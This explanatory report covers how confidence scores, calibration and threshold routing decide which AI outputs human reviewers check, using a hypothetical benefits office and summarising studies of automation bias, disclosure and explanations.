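A claim scored 0.90 gets one decision, because the alternative scores only 0.10. Claims scored 0.70 or 0.55 get both "grant" and "refuse", which amounts to sending them to an officer without a recommendation. The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, as long as new claims come from the same population as the checked ones or, more exactly, as long as shuffling the order of all the claims wouldn't change their joint probability.

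On the 1,000 claims, the sets contain the right decision 95% of the time, more than the promised 90%. Yet for handwritten claims scored 0.90, they contain it only 66% of the time, the same as before. The guarantee is an average over all claims, so easy cases can make up for failures in a small group. FacilityAudit-Agent, which also offers 90% sets, has the same weakness with rare categories. Only 335 of its 39,358 test cases belong to L2, papers about the instrument itself, so missing all of them would lower coverage by less than one percentage point. An office can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but it then needs enough checked cases in each, as multicalibration does.

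If the population changes, the scores are no longer guaranteed to be calibrated even on average unless someone adjusts for the change. *A Deployment Audit* handles a changed base rate by dividing its labelled local patients into three groups. It uses one to correct the scores, another to set the cut-offs and the last to test the result, so that no patient's outcome is used in more than one step. This is sound practice, but it uses up scarce labels quickly.

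Human review can itself cause a shift. If officers fully check only the low-scoring claims, the office collects no outcomes for claims scored 0.90 and never discovers the handwriting problem. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, address this with a conformal method that weights past reviewed cases by their relevance to the new one and accounts for how the system selected them. The method also recalibrates whenever the model learns from a reviewer's answer, since an update can invalidate earlier safety checks. They report that it made 25% to 81% fewer requests for human review than comparison methods on four datasets. The guarantee still holds only on average, and it assumes that new cases keep coming from the same population and that the human reviewer is always right.

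### Distance from the training data

Another approach examines the training data instead of relying on the score. Asudeh and Shahbazi treat a prediction as suspect if the training data contain few similar cases, or if the similar cases had conflicting outcomes. A claim from a fishing crew paid by share of the catch might get a high score even though the training data contain almost no claims like it, and this kind of measure could warn the officer.

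Such a warning depends on what counts as similar. Two claims can have the same income, rent and household size and differ only in a clause of the employment contract that decides the case. A claim's distance from the training data also doesn't convert directly into a chance of error, since an unusual claim may be easy to judge and a common one hard. Calculating that distance requires access to the training data or a good summary of it, which an office that buys a commercial language model normally won't have.

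For new kinds of case, the right answers are often not yet known. Dey and colleagues propose training a probe to predict correctness on old cases with known outcomes, running it on new cases without outcomes, and adjusting the scores to match its predictions. This can work even if the probe misjudges individual cases, as long as its errors average out at each score. But if the probe learned from typed forms and is too optimistic about handwriting, more unlabelled claims won't correct it. They also prove that two populations can look identical in their unlabelled cases and still differ in how often the system is right at the same score. An office that takes on a new kind of claim therefore needs to check some of those claims fully before it can know what a score of 0.90 means for them.

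## Can a score threshold decide which outputs people check?

An office that can't fully check every file has to choose which ones to check. Many choose by threshold routing: outputs that score at or above a threshold take effect without individual review, and the rest go to a person. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that pass. (Papers often call it "coverage", which is easy to confuse with data coverage.)

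The benefits office's system gives only three scores, so the office has three thresholds to choose from:

| Claims that pass | Acceptance rate | Wrong among passed claims | Wrong among reviewed claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored 0.90 | 50% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| Scored 0.70 or more | 80% | 170 of 800 (21%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 100% | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | none reviewed |

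Accepting more claims saves work but raises the error rate among those accepted. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) traces this trade-off to Chow's 1970 work and argues that the error rate for accepted outputs cannot be interpreted without the acceptance rate.

Passing every claim scored 0.90 halves the workload and lets 50 errors through. Of these, 34 are among the 100 handwritten claims described in the previous section. If a person also checked those 100 claims, 16 errors would remain among the 400 passed claims, or 4%. No threshold can separate the handwritten claims from the typed ones, because they have the same score. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), accepting only confident outputs generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

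Raising the threshold never increases the number of accepted outputs, but it doesn't always make the accepted ones more accurate. The backwards system from earlier was right on 88% of outputs scored 0.72 and 72% of those scored 0.88. Raising its threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would increase the error rate among accepted outputs from 20% to 28%.

### What a check is worth

The right threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that an output is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the result is still wrong after review. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

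$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong decision costs the benefits office 20 times as much as a check, and officers reach the wrong decision in 5% of the files they check. Checking then breaks even when the AI's output has a 1 − 1/20 − 0.05 = 0.90 chance of being right. Among claims scored 0.90, typed ones should pass unchecked because the AI is right on 96% of them, but handwritten ones should go to an officer because it is right on only 66%. If a wrongful refusal costs 100 times as much as a check, the break-even point for refusals rises to 0.94, so refusals and grants need different thresholds.

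The rule also has the uncomfortable consequence that an office with worse reviewers would pass more outputs. If officers were wrong in 30% of the files they checked, the break-even point would fall to 0.65.

Many offices instead set the threshold according to staff time. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tested this on an AI-assisted accounting system, using data from their employer, Docyt. They trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm the system's categorisation of a transaction, then sent the 20% with the lowest scores to people. Of those transactions, 92.5% needed correction. The other 80% of transactions accounted for 29.1% of all corrections.

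These figures imply that about 26% of all transactions needed correction, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only about 77% of them within a 20% review budget. The second model caught 71%. Most of the missed corrections therefore come from the budget and not from the scores. Almost one in ten passed transactions still needed correction, which the bookkeepers could not have guessed from a queue consisting almost entirely of real errors. (A "correction" here is any change a bookkeeper made, whether or not it was right.)

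Catching more errors usually means accepting fewer outputs without review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a more cautious method raised the share of errors sent to people from about 68% to about 87%. But it decided only about 21% of cases automatically, compared with 51% to 59% for a language model alone.

### Good calibration isn't enough

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared scoring methods by how many answers each could accept at a fixed accuracy. A small open model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. Nearly all the questions required finding the answer in a given passage. For each method, Alves and Vermeersch looked for a threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers were right.

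| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC | Acceptance rate at 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that reads the model's activations | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate model built to choose among fixed options | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| The same model, asked to grade its answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

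The three methods with the lowest ECE were nearly useless for routing. Stated confidence took only eight values across all the answers, and none of them identified a group of answers that was 95% correct. The probe had the worst calibration in the table, but this did little harm because Alves and Vermeersch chose its threshold from observed accuracy and didn't treat the score as a probability.

AUROC is a better guide, but it describes the whole ranking, and a strict threshold depends only on the top. Token probabilities have an AUROC not far below the probe's, but a strict threshold on them accepts a quarter as many answers as one on the probe's scores, because more errors are among their highest-scoring answers.

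The probe's threshold also transferred poorly. On six other sets of questions, where the model was right 65% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 gave 88% accuracy among accepted answers instead of 95%. Even when Alves and Vermeersch chose a new threshold using the answers to those questions, the probe could accept only 20.7% of the model's answers while keeping accuracy at 95%. Gemma 2 2B is far weaker than current commercial models, whose stated confidence is often more informative, so the ranking of methods may not hold for them.

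### One threshold, eight set-ups

A threshold can also behave differently when only the instructions change. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) combines an experiment with an analysis of UK and EU policy documents. In the experiment, GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already assigned each question a topic, and accuracy here means agreement with those coders.

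Yorke compared eight configurations that an office might choose. The default included topic descriptions, a coding rule and six examples, and required a label in a structured format. Others left out the examples, added the historical period or the speaker's party, allowed free text, or had the model reason before answering. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

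The eight configurations did not all give the same label on 291 of the 1,199 questions with a complete set of answers (24.3%). An office looking only at accuracy could miss this and treat them as interchangeable. Some of this variation is random. When Yorke ran the default five times without changes, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other configurations each disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

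Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging for review every output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The table compares the default with the configuration that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
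| Accuracy, passed outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Wrong labels passed, out of 1,200 outputs | about 126 | about 372 |

With the default, the threshold flagged about two thirds of the wrong labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only about 11 outputs and missed nearly every error. An office that switched from the default to step-by-step reasoning and kept the same threshold would have almost nothing left to review, and might mistake this for an improvement.

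The way Yorke extracted the score may explain much of this difference. The score is the highest probability the model gives any valid topic code at one selected token. If the model reasons before it answers, that token may come before the final label, so the score may not refer to the label. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that reasoning makes a model more confident, but it shows how easily a routing system can use a number that measures something else, without any sign of the problem in the accuracy figures.

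The results also come from one task and one older model, and human coders can be wrong. In one question, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five configurations filed it under law and crime, while three other configurations chose social welfare, which is also reasonable. No reviewers took part, so the experiment didn't measure how many flagged errors people would have corrected.

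### When the answers agree

Another way to choose files for review is to run the system several times and have people check only the outputs on which the runs disagree. All eight of Yorke's configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, but for 191 of these the shared label differed from the human coding. Accepting unanimous labels would therefore cover 76% of the questions with an error rate of 21%. The default configuration's score threshold accepted fewer questions, 64%, but had a lower error rate, 16%.

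Disagreement was more informative. The default's label was right on only about 40% of the 291 disputed questions, so those questions are good candidates for review.

The disputed questions are poor candidates for deletion. Dropping them from the test raises the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. It also changes the mix of topics, since it removes half of the questions on public lands. A supplier that reports 79% should therefore also report how many cases it left out, and of what kind.

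Yorke's configurations all used the same model, so they could easily share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied agreement on harder questions, using runs submitted by 53 participants in a graduate course. Each participant asked models from the GPT-4.1 family the same question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases.

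Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content in only 35% of 48 test cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 56%.

Asking a different company's model is of limited help because the two models can make the same mistakes. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as would be expected from each model's answering habits alone. The sample was small, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. None of the GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model, so newer systems may do better.

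On easier material, agreement among extra answers ranks answers reasonably well but may still do worse than simpler scores. On the trivia questions Meyer and colleagues used, agreement among three extra answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, while stated confidence had 0.96 and 0.94.

### A missed target and a useful threshold

An office can use past cases to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate, but the error rate on new cases may be higher. Nandakishore (2026, *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*) tested this on Laya Typed-Decisions, a small open model trained for four kinds of work, including invoice processing and security incidents. He preregistered the routing analysis. The test used 400 invented cases with five questions each. Another AI model supplied the reference answers, so "wrong" means that Laya disagreed with that model.

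Nandakishore used half the cases to correct the scores and to find the lowest threshold with at most 10% errors among accepted decisions. He then applied both to the other half. He also retrained the model and repeated the procedure, this time setting the correction and threshold on separate validation cases and testing on all 400.

| | Released model | Retrained copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 |
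| Error among accepted decisions, cases used to set it | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Error among accepted decisions, new cases | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| Acceptance rate, new cases | 67% | 58% |

The released model clearly missed the target. The retrained copy's small miss could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 8.6% to 12.4%. The scores were still useful in both tests, because accepted decisions were 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points more accurate than a random selection of the same size.

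The procedure failed because it used the same cases to fit the correction and to choose the threshold. Isotonic regression, the flexible correction from an earlier section, had lowered the scores of the errors in those cases, so the threshold looked safer than it was. In a follow-up analysis, temperature scaling with a threshold of 0.75 gave an error rate of 10.0% on the new cases. Requiring the upper end of the 95% interval, and not just the estimate, to meet the target led to a threshold of 0.80, with an error rate of 10.1% and an acceptance rate of 53%. Nandakishore ran these analyses after seeing the failure, so they are weaker evidence than the preregistered result.

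The average also hid uneven results. Of the 177 accepted security decisions, 26 were wrong, including one with a corrected score of 1.0. Missing information lowered confidence far too little. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from customer-service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 11 points.

A threshold worked better for Sem-Detect, a tool that judges whether a scientific peer review was written by a person, written by a person and polished by AI, or generated entirely by AI. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) found in *Sem-Detect* that the tool's average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of reviews automatically and was right on 94.7% of them.

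The results for each category imply an overall accuracy of about 88%, so the threshold sent roughly two thirds of the errors to a person while flagging only a fifth of the reviews. That is a good use of people's time. The threshold also reduced the tool's main error, labeling purely human reviews as polished by AI.

However, the test reviews came from the same AI models and prompts as the training data. With unfamiliar models, Sem-Detect recognised only 67% of fully AI-generated reviews instead of 91%, although when it did label a review fully AI-generated, the label was still reliable. Duarte and colleagues advise treating its result as one signal among many, since a false accusation can damage a reviewer's reputation.

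### Sampling the outputs that pass

The office can learn whether the passed outputs are right by fully checking a random sample of them. Alves and Vermeersch likewise recommend that people review some high-confidence answers to notice changes in the cases and to supply data for retraining.

A sample with no errors still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

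$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 passed outputs gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. One error would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

The bound applies only to the outputs the office sampled from. Suppose 2% of passed claims come from self-employed people. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of their claims, and six error-free claims are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. The office would need about 60 error-free claims from self-employed people to lower the bound to 5%, and 300 to lower it to 1%. It should therefore draw separate samples for groups that were rare or missing in the original test.

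When the office combines separate samples, it needs to weight each by its share of the claims passed. Suppose it checks 50 typed and 50 handwritten claims scored 0.90, and finds errors in two of the typed claims (4%) and 17 of the handwritten ones (34%). If typed claims make up 80% of those passed, the estimated error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%. Combining the samples without weights would give 19%.

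The office has to choose the files at random. The *Careful Judge* method of Zhang and colleagues also sends people some outputs whose scores would pass, but it favours those most useful for training the model. That makes good use of reviewers' time, but the error rate in such a selection doesn't represent the error rate among all passed outputs unless an analyst adjusts for how the system chose them. Complaints can't replace a random sample either, because people who don't realise a decision is wrong don't complain. As in a calibration test, officers should judge each file before they see the AI's recommendation. The office also needs a new sample whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

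Sampling measures errors but corrects only those in the claims sampled. If the office checks 50 of its 500 passed claims, about 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations will still take effect. The sample is valuable because its results can change which claims officers check. With 17 errors in 50 handwritten claims, the estimated error rate for that group is 34%, give or take 13 percentage points. Even the low end is about twice the 10% error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile, so the office has good reason to send every handwritten claim to an officer, whatever its score.

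## How do people respond to confidence scores and to facts about a system?

Sending a handwritten claim to an officer removes an error only if the officer notices that the recommendation is wrong. A confidence score or a fact about the system might help the officer notice. Researchers test this by measuring three things. Trust is what people think of a system, usually measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is how closely their decisions follow its outputs. Decision accuracy is how often their final decisions are right.

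These three don't always change together. Suppose officers review all 1,000 of the benefits office's recommendations, 730 of them right and 270 wrong. There are only two options, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

| Officers accept | Right decisions | Wrong recommendations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of right and 80% of wrong recommendations | 638 | 54 |
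| 90% of right and 90% of wrong recommendations | 684 | 27 |
| 80% of right and 40% of wrong recommendations | 746 | 162 |

If a leaflet about the system moves the officers from the first row to the second, they rely on the system more and decide more accurately, but they catch half as many errors. The officers are more likely to follow right recommendations than wrong ones only in the third row. That is also the only row in which they beat the system alone, which would get 730 right. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs automation bias.

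None of the experiments below tested professionals on cases from their own field. Most participants were volunteers recruited online.

### Scores and decision accuracy

In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a confidence score with each AI recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, so the scores improved trust calibration, but people's decisions did not become more accurate. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), accuracy did not improve because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

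The same could happen in the benefits office, where 100 of the 200 recommendations scored 0.55 are wrong. If the low score leads officers to ignore these recommendations, but they can decide only half of the claims correctly themselves, they get no more claims right than the system did. If they can decide 90% correctly, they get 80 more right. Reviewers can use a score to judge when to doubt an output, but they still need a better way to reach the answer.

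The format of the score may also matter. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people to judge whether photographs of skin showed cancer. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person judged 15 images, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for 12 of them. There were four versions of the display:

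- the suggestion with no score
- the raw score, such as "AI Confidence: 82"
- a score corrected for calibration, such as 72
- the corrected score as a frequency: out of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

Cao and colleagues looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. With the frequency format, participants switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher. With the other two kinds of score, or no score, switching had no detectable relation to the AI's confidence.

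However, no format reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw score, 14 of 23 with the corrected score and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These numbers are too small to rule out even a large difference between formats. The scores could also mislead. The AI misjudged three images, with raw scores of 0.94, 0.82 and 0.64. The image scored 0.94 showed a cancer that the AI called benign and that 86% of participants had recognised on their own, so most participants would have given up a right answer if they had trusted the score.

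Without the AI, participants were right 53% of the time, and seeing its suggestion raised this to 67%, still below the AI's own 80%. They had been very cautious at first, calling 59% of the images cancer when only three of the 15 were. When the AI agreed with their first answer, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100, and they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. That added confidence can be misplaced, because people and the AI can make the same mistake, as 88% of participants did on one image.

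This experiment is weak evidence about calibration itself. Cao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 before the correction and 0.06 after it, but they used only 50 images and chose the correction method using those same images, so much of the improvement could be chance. The frequency format also showed people a lower number, 51, so its effect may not come from the format alone.

### What people infer from the wording

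Answers from a language model often come without a score, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the models'.

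That remedy requires internal confidence that helps predict whether the answer is right. Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI model chooses a piece to match and places it on a board the person can't see. They showed 210 UK residents recordings of this task and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move or intervene. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five versions.

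| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and a warning on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and a warning when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

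When people had only the original message, they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped, even though it didn't mention confidence, because people could compare it with the piece they wanted.

Warnings on wrong moves helped further, but Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to place them, which no working system could do. The more realistic version placed warnings using the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, no better than chance. When it put warnings on correct moves, people accepted 49% of them, compared with 87% of the same moves when they saw only a description. Overall, this version did not differ significantly from the description alone, and its warnings may have done harm. An office that turns weak scores into phrases such as "this may need checking" could make its officers more hesitant without making them better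 at finding errors.

Participants only judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. A live reviewer could also ask the AI a question or correct it.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Sometimes a reviewer's best answer is that the file doesn't settle the matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were free to decline. IBM Think, IBM's news site, reports that in the first experiment people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people who could consult an AI model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

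Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with access to AI. Yet access to AI nearly doubled their confidence. (Capraro gave IBM Think a larger figure, a factor of 2.5.)

Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but it may have been a reasonable response, because someone who believes that an AI model is usually right has a good reason to answer more often after consulting it. The participants may have overestimated the model's accuracy on obscure film questions, since nobody had told them what it was.

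The effect also appeared when the advice was shown without anyone asking for it, as it is in most review software. In three of the experiments, participants gained money for right answers, lost money for wrong ones and got nothing for declining to answer. These incentives led them to follow the AI less and answer more accurately. In two of the three, they also declined significantly more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The experiments did not test whether a confidence score or a warning would have helped, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think reported on it.

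### Does information about a system help, or only reassure?

Supporters of disclosure argue that reviewers who know how accurate a system is, and where it fails, can better judge when to follow it. Critics reply that people take technical information as a sign of quality and then follow the system more, whether it is right or wrong. Experiments can test these claims by measuring whether people given the information accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, which would suggest that it helps, or more of both, which would suggest that it only reassures them.

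In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of information directly. They paid 272 US adults to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 people after ten practice cases and was told after every decision whether it was right. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time.

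| Group | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and told beforehand that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and a confidence score for each case | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The gains are small, since 3.5 percentage points over the bare suggestion is about one or two more right answers out of 40. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

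To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the group each person belonged to. A participant might see "80%" for overall accuracy and "82.5%" for similar people.

The reliance results are more informative than the averages. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the confidence score was appropriately low (below 80%) on four and misleadingly high on the other four. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed a suggestion, compared with seeing the suggestion alone. A value of 1 means no change.

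| | Told "80%" | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, low score | 1.4 (not significant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI wrong, high score | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.8 | 1.9 |

If someone would otherwise follow 80% of suggestions, multiplying their odds of following a suggestion by 2.1 raises that share to 89%, multiplying by 0.6 lowers it to 71%, and multiplying by 2.8 raises it to 92%.

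Showing people the AI's overall accuracy raised their reliance on it by about the same factor whether it was right or wrong, as the critics predict. The confidence score and the accuracy on similar people, which both varied from case to case, helped people separate right suggestions from wrong ones only when those figures were informative. When the AI was wrong but its confidence score was high, the score made people more likely to accept the wrong suggestion. Accuracy on similar people misled them slightly less than the confidence score did, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

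The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI or how well they thought it knew its own limitations, so an office that evaluated its disclosure with a staff survey would have missed these changes in behaviour. The immediate feedback may also have helped participants learn what the scores meant, but a benefits officer may never find out whether a particular decision was right.

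Earlier work suggests that telling people an AI's accuracy can make them rely on it more, even when that accuracy is low. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment with two possible answers in which people relied more on an AI after learning its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance.

### When more information makes things worse

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) designed a case in which good information should have led people to reject the system. Their model uses only race and gender to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass.

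This model's 93.7% accuracy looks impressive unless readers also know that predicting a pass for every candidate would be right 94.8% of the time. Both figures are high because most candidates pass.

The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each of them eight candidates with the model's predictions. The basic version of the screen included the candidate's profile and the name of the university whose computer scientists had built the model. A second version added accuracy statistics. The fullest version also had charts comparing the candidate with others on grades and similar measures, plus the actual exam results of three similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed how the model made its predictions. The researchers use the term "trust junk" for material that raises trust without helping anyone judge the model.

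People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong. Their trust ratings averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the basic version. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the basic version noticed a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did with either of the fuller versions. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

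The accuracy statistics alone had less effect. Agreement hardly changed, but people rated the model as fairer to different races (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Their answers to three other questions about bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Because the fullest version added both charts and similar candidates, the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm. The experiment also used an extreme model and showed each person only eight predictions. A reviewer who saw hundreds of cases might notice the pattern.

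Both experiments showed participants information about similar past cases, but the effects were opposite. Behzad and colleagues showed participants how often the AI had been right about similar people, which is directly relevant to whether to believe it this time. Correll and colleagues showed participants what had happened to similar candidates but left out what the model had predicted for them. Since most Black men in the data had passed, showing the predictions next to the results would have exposed the model's errors.

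The critics' argument therefore holds best for information that stays the same from case to case, such as the developer's name, the size of the dataset or overall accuracy. Such facts can correct a reviewer's general opinion of a system, but they can't help distinguish one output from another. A known limitation can, if the reviewer can recognise the cases it applies to. For example, an officer who sees a handwritten form can immediately use the fact that the benefits system is right on 66% of handwritten claims scored 0.90. None of these experiments tested a written list of such limitations. The figures for similar people come closest, but they appeared automatically next to each case, so nobody had to remember them.

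### Explanations that people can check

Explanations of individual outputs can make people more accurate or only more confident, depending on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

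A second experiment with similar puzzles compared five groups of 20 people. The AI was right on six of each person's ten puzzles. People without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the image or a probability for each option made no significant difference to accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

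On logic questions from the law school entrance exam, written explanations did much better. Again, each group had 20 people and the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Added to the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
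| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the language model's explanations, people used more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as supporters of disclosure predict. They also scored well above the AI's own 60%. A plausible reason is that the whole argument is in the text, so a reader can check each step against the question, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. Still, people with these explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

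These results need replication because each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, so one is probably a copying mistake.

Similarly, a benefits officer can take a minute to check the statement "The claimant's income is £40 below the limit, according to the March payslip". The statement "The claimant's profile is consistent with eligible households" may sound convincing, but it gives the officer nothing to check.

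### Which assessments to show, and which cases to automate

If a confident score makes people work less hard, they might decide better without it, so perhaps an AI system should sometimes withhold its assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to test this without trying every possible design. The paper applies it to a fact-checking task in which ordinary US adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. Participants earned a bonus of 35 cents for each right answer.

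Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements people judge correctly when they see x. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below it, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. Automation is therefore more accurate than an assisted person when

$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 0.50, they were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from copying it, but when it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy it.

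V curves upwards across the whole scale, so showing people the AI's exact probability is best for any case that a person decides. For example, suppose half of a set of statements have an AI probability of 0.24 and half have 0.81. People shown these numbers are right about 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. People told only the average probability, 0.525, are right about 63% of the time. This calculation assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, and not on how the designer grouped the cases behind it.

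Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on about 2,000 other people. The table adds the AI alone for comparison.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People | AI probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI | (no people) | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI assessment | 74.7% |
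| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI probability | 74.9% |

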